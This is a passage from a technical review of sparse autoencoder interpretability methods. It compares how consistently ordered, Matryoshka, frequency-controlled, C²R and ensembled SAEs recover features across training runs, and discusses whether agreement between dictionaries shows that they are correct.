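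A small example contradicts this theorem. Two features lie 30 degrees apart and never occur together. They are present in 60 and 40 per cent of inputs, with strength 1. One latent may be active per input, and both cut-offs have equal weight. The true dictionary has an error of 0.4 with the first latent alone and 0 with both, or 0.2 on average. A single latent halfway between the features, used for both of them, has an error of 0.067 at either cut-off. The ordered loss is therefore lower when the features are merged, whatever the seed. The proof assumes that using an idle last latent can always lower the loss, but here using it for the second feature increases the error at the first cut-off.

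Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, five active at a time. Agreement compares pairs of runs, and recovery compares each run with the true directions:

| SAE | Agreement | Recovery | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cut-offs | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random cut-offs | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.031 |
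| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE was best on all three measures, which surprised the researchers because it has less freedom than the others. In a second synthetic test, its agreement was similar to the baselines' and its error was higher.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, the order of matched latents correlated at almost 0.8 between seeds. But average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was slightly worse. The early latents agreed better than those in a Matryoshka SAE with random cut-offs, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Ordering may therefore help most with common features, which already agree best across seeds.

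### Controlling when latents are active

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, divide the latents into groups and set in advance how often the latents in each group should be active. During training, they adjust each latent's bias, the constant added to its input, to move its activity towards the target. A lower bias makes a latent active less often, and a higher one can revive a dead latent. This adjustment replaces both the L1 penalty and the fixed number of active latents in a TopK SAE.

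Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers all the features if the data follow their statistical model. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that the method produces more consistent dictionaries than TopK without worsening the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They also class L1 training as consistent and TopK as inconsistent, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose and contradicts Song and colleagues. Researchers still have to choose the target frequencies, and a model's own features may not occur at those frequencies.

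Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, aim at splitting and absorption by adding a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and add

ρ²·(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Here zᵢ lists latent i's activations across the batch, and ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

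Suppose a feature has strength 1 on four inputs. If one latent covers all four, its list of activations has Euclidean length 2. If two latents cover two inputs each, their lengths add up to 2.83. The new penalty can therefore discourage this kind of split, while the L1 penalty cannot because it is 4 in both cases. The factor ρ² keeps unrelated latents from merging, though distinct features with similar directions could still be merged.

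In tests on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption. Reconstruction worsened only when Jin and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 5 to 10. Matryoshka SAEs had even less splitting and absorption, but reconstructed worse.

The "consistency" in the method's name refers to consistency across different inputs within one run. Jin and colleagues repeated training with five seeds to check that their scores held up, but this doesn't test whether the five dictionaries matched. Less splitting should leave fewer ways for runs to differ, but confirming this would require comparing the dictionaries directly.

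### Training or combining several SAEs

An early proposal was to train several SAEs side by side and reward them for agreeing. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, add this penalty for each pair of SAEs:

α·(1 − average best cosine between their latents)

They also restart an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

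Five SAEs were trained together on GPT-2, with between 6 and 30 active latents each. The penalty lowered the reconstruction error of the sparsest SAE from 0.00160 to 0.00132 but raised that of the least sparse from 0.00105 to 0.00114. These SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, so the penalty's effect could differ after full training.

When dictionaries are trained together with a loss that directly rewards agreement, their agreement is weak evidence of anything else. A fair test would be to train two such groups separately and compare a dictionary from each.

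Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the runs independent and combine the results. One method averages the reconstructions of eight SAEs with different seeds, which amounts to joining their dictionaries and dividing every latent activation by eight. The other, boosting, trains SAEs in sequence, each on the error that the previous ones left. The table compares both with a single SAE that has as many latents as all eight together:

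| | One large SAE | Averaging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: agreement | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-160M: explained variance | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B: agreement | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
| Gemma-2-2B: explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

The agreement score overstates the benefit of averaging. It scores each latent by its best match in any of four other ensembles, which together contain 32 independently trained SAEs. A latent with a 10 per cent chance of recurring in any one SAE would recur in at least one of the 32 SAEs 97 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent if there were only four to search. Averaging can therefore raise the score without making any single run more reliable.

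Averaging also fills the combined dictionary with near-copies. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from a classifier by switching off the 20 latents most related to gender. Averaging did worse than the single large SAE, probably because other copies of those latents remained active. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by removing near-duplicates from their pooled dictionary.

### Whether agreement shows that a dictionary is right

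If a model has a unique list of true features, two runs that disagree cannot both have recovered exactly that list. The mistake may be mild, as in the oversized dictionaries of Song and colleagues, where the runs differed mainly in which features they had duplicated.

Agreement between dictionaries does not show that they are correct. Training an SAE twice with the same seed, data and settings gives the same dictionary, apart from hardware effects, even if that dictionary is wrong. Agreement can also mislead when only the seed is shared. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with two different text collections. When the SAEs had the same seed, their latents were in nearly the same order and agreement was 0.8. The researchers suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values.

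Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs in Gemma Scope share a seed, which creates the same risk. Balagansky and co-workers had used these SAEs to match latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. If two SAEs of the same size start from the same weights, latent 500 in one layer begins in the same direction as latent 500 in the next, and the two may still match after training because neither moved far. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so some of the matches are probably real. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed would show how many matches remain.

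Using different seeds does not entirely solve the problem, because a training method can lead every run to the same error, as the ordered loss does when it merges two features. In the experiment with 100 known features, ordinary SAEs resembled each other (0.572) more than they resembled the true features (0.479). We would not expect this if the runs had only the true features in common. The result also contradicts a pattern in Song and colleagues' synthetic data, where agreement was a practical lower bound on recovery.

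Agreement between dictionaries is still useful evidence that a latent matches a true feature. Marks and colleagues trained two ordinary SAEs on data with 512 known features. A latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. However, about 5 to 15 latents per SAE, depending on the run, closely matched a latent in the other SAE but matched no true feature. Most of these were rarely active, so checking how often shared latents are active would catch many of them.

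Evidence that a learned dictionary is correct has to come from tests with a known answer. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with one latent per object on a vision model's activations. They measured how accurately the best single latent indicated whether each object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94.5 per cent and TopK 81.4 per cent. Because each object is missing from most images, a latent that was never active would score between 56 and 80 per cent. The archetypal SAE is therefore a real improvement over TopK, whose result is modest.

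Song and colleagues argue that learned dictionaries need to agree so that results can be reproduced. If one team reports that a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) controls refusals, and a second team retrains the SAE and finds no such latent, the second team cannot repeat the experiment on its own dictionary. Publishing the original SAE lets anyone check the claim about that latent, but it does not show that the claim is about the language model rather than one training run of the SAE.

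This argument is strongest for SAEs that many people will reuse. For a single applied project, Song and colleagues think longer training can be a better use of compute than extra seeds. They also warn that selecting for agreement may favour common patterns over rare ones, such as features for languages with little training text.

### Reporting only what does not vary

Researchers can also leave the dictionaries as they are and report only what holds in every run. For individual latents, this normally requires several SAEs. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single SAE to predict which latents would recur. Their predictor ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, a little more often than one based on crowding alone. It could help someone with only one SAE decide which latents to trust, although training the predictor requires SAEs from several seeds.

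When the individual latents vary, their subspace may not. Put the directions of a group of linearly independent latents into the columns of a matrix B. The part of an activation x that lies in their subspace is

B·(BᵀB)⁻¹·Bᵀ·x

Replacing B with B·M, for any invertible M, leaves the subspace spanned by B's columns unchanged. Removing that subspace from the activations therefore has the same effect on the model whichever axes an SAE learned within it. Such an experiment can support the claim that a model needs the information in a certain plane to predict the day of the week, but it cannot show that the plane contains seven features or that one axis in it represents "Tuesday". Even the claim about needing the information is weak if the subspace is large, as it was for the unstable latents in GPT-2.

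Groups of latents are useful when dictionaries use different numbers of latents for the same concept. Chen and colleagues cite work by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), who found groups that remained remarkably stable across training runs. One dictionary might have a single latent for "blue", and another might have separate latents for blue circles, squares and triangles. If we check whether any latent in the group is active, we can use either dictionary to support the claim that the model represents blue on a given input, but not to determine how many features for blue the model has. The rule for choosing the group also has to work without knowledge of a particular run, or the choice of group becomes a new source of disagreement.

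Products of weights can be computed without a dictionary. In an attention head without rotary position encoding, W_Qᵀ·W_K is the same for every choice of axes inside the head. If u and v are two directions in the residual stream, uᵀ·(W_Qᵀ·W_K)·v also stays the same when the stream is rotated, as long as u and v rotate with it. This value can support a claim about how strongly u at one token draws the head's attention to v at another. But if u and v come from an SAE, the claim is only as reproducible as those two latents, because retraining the SAE with a new seed may replace either of them.
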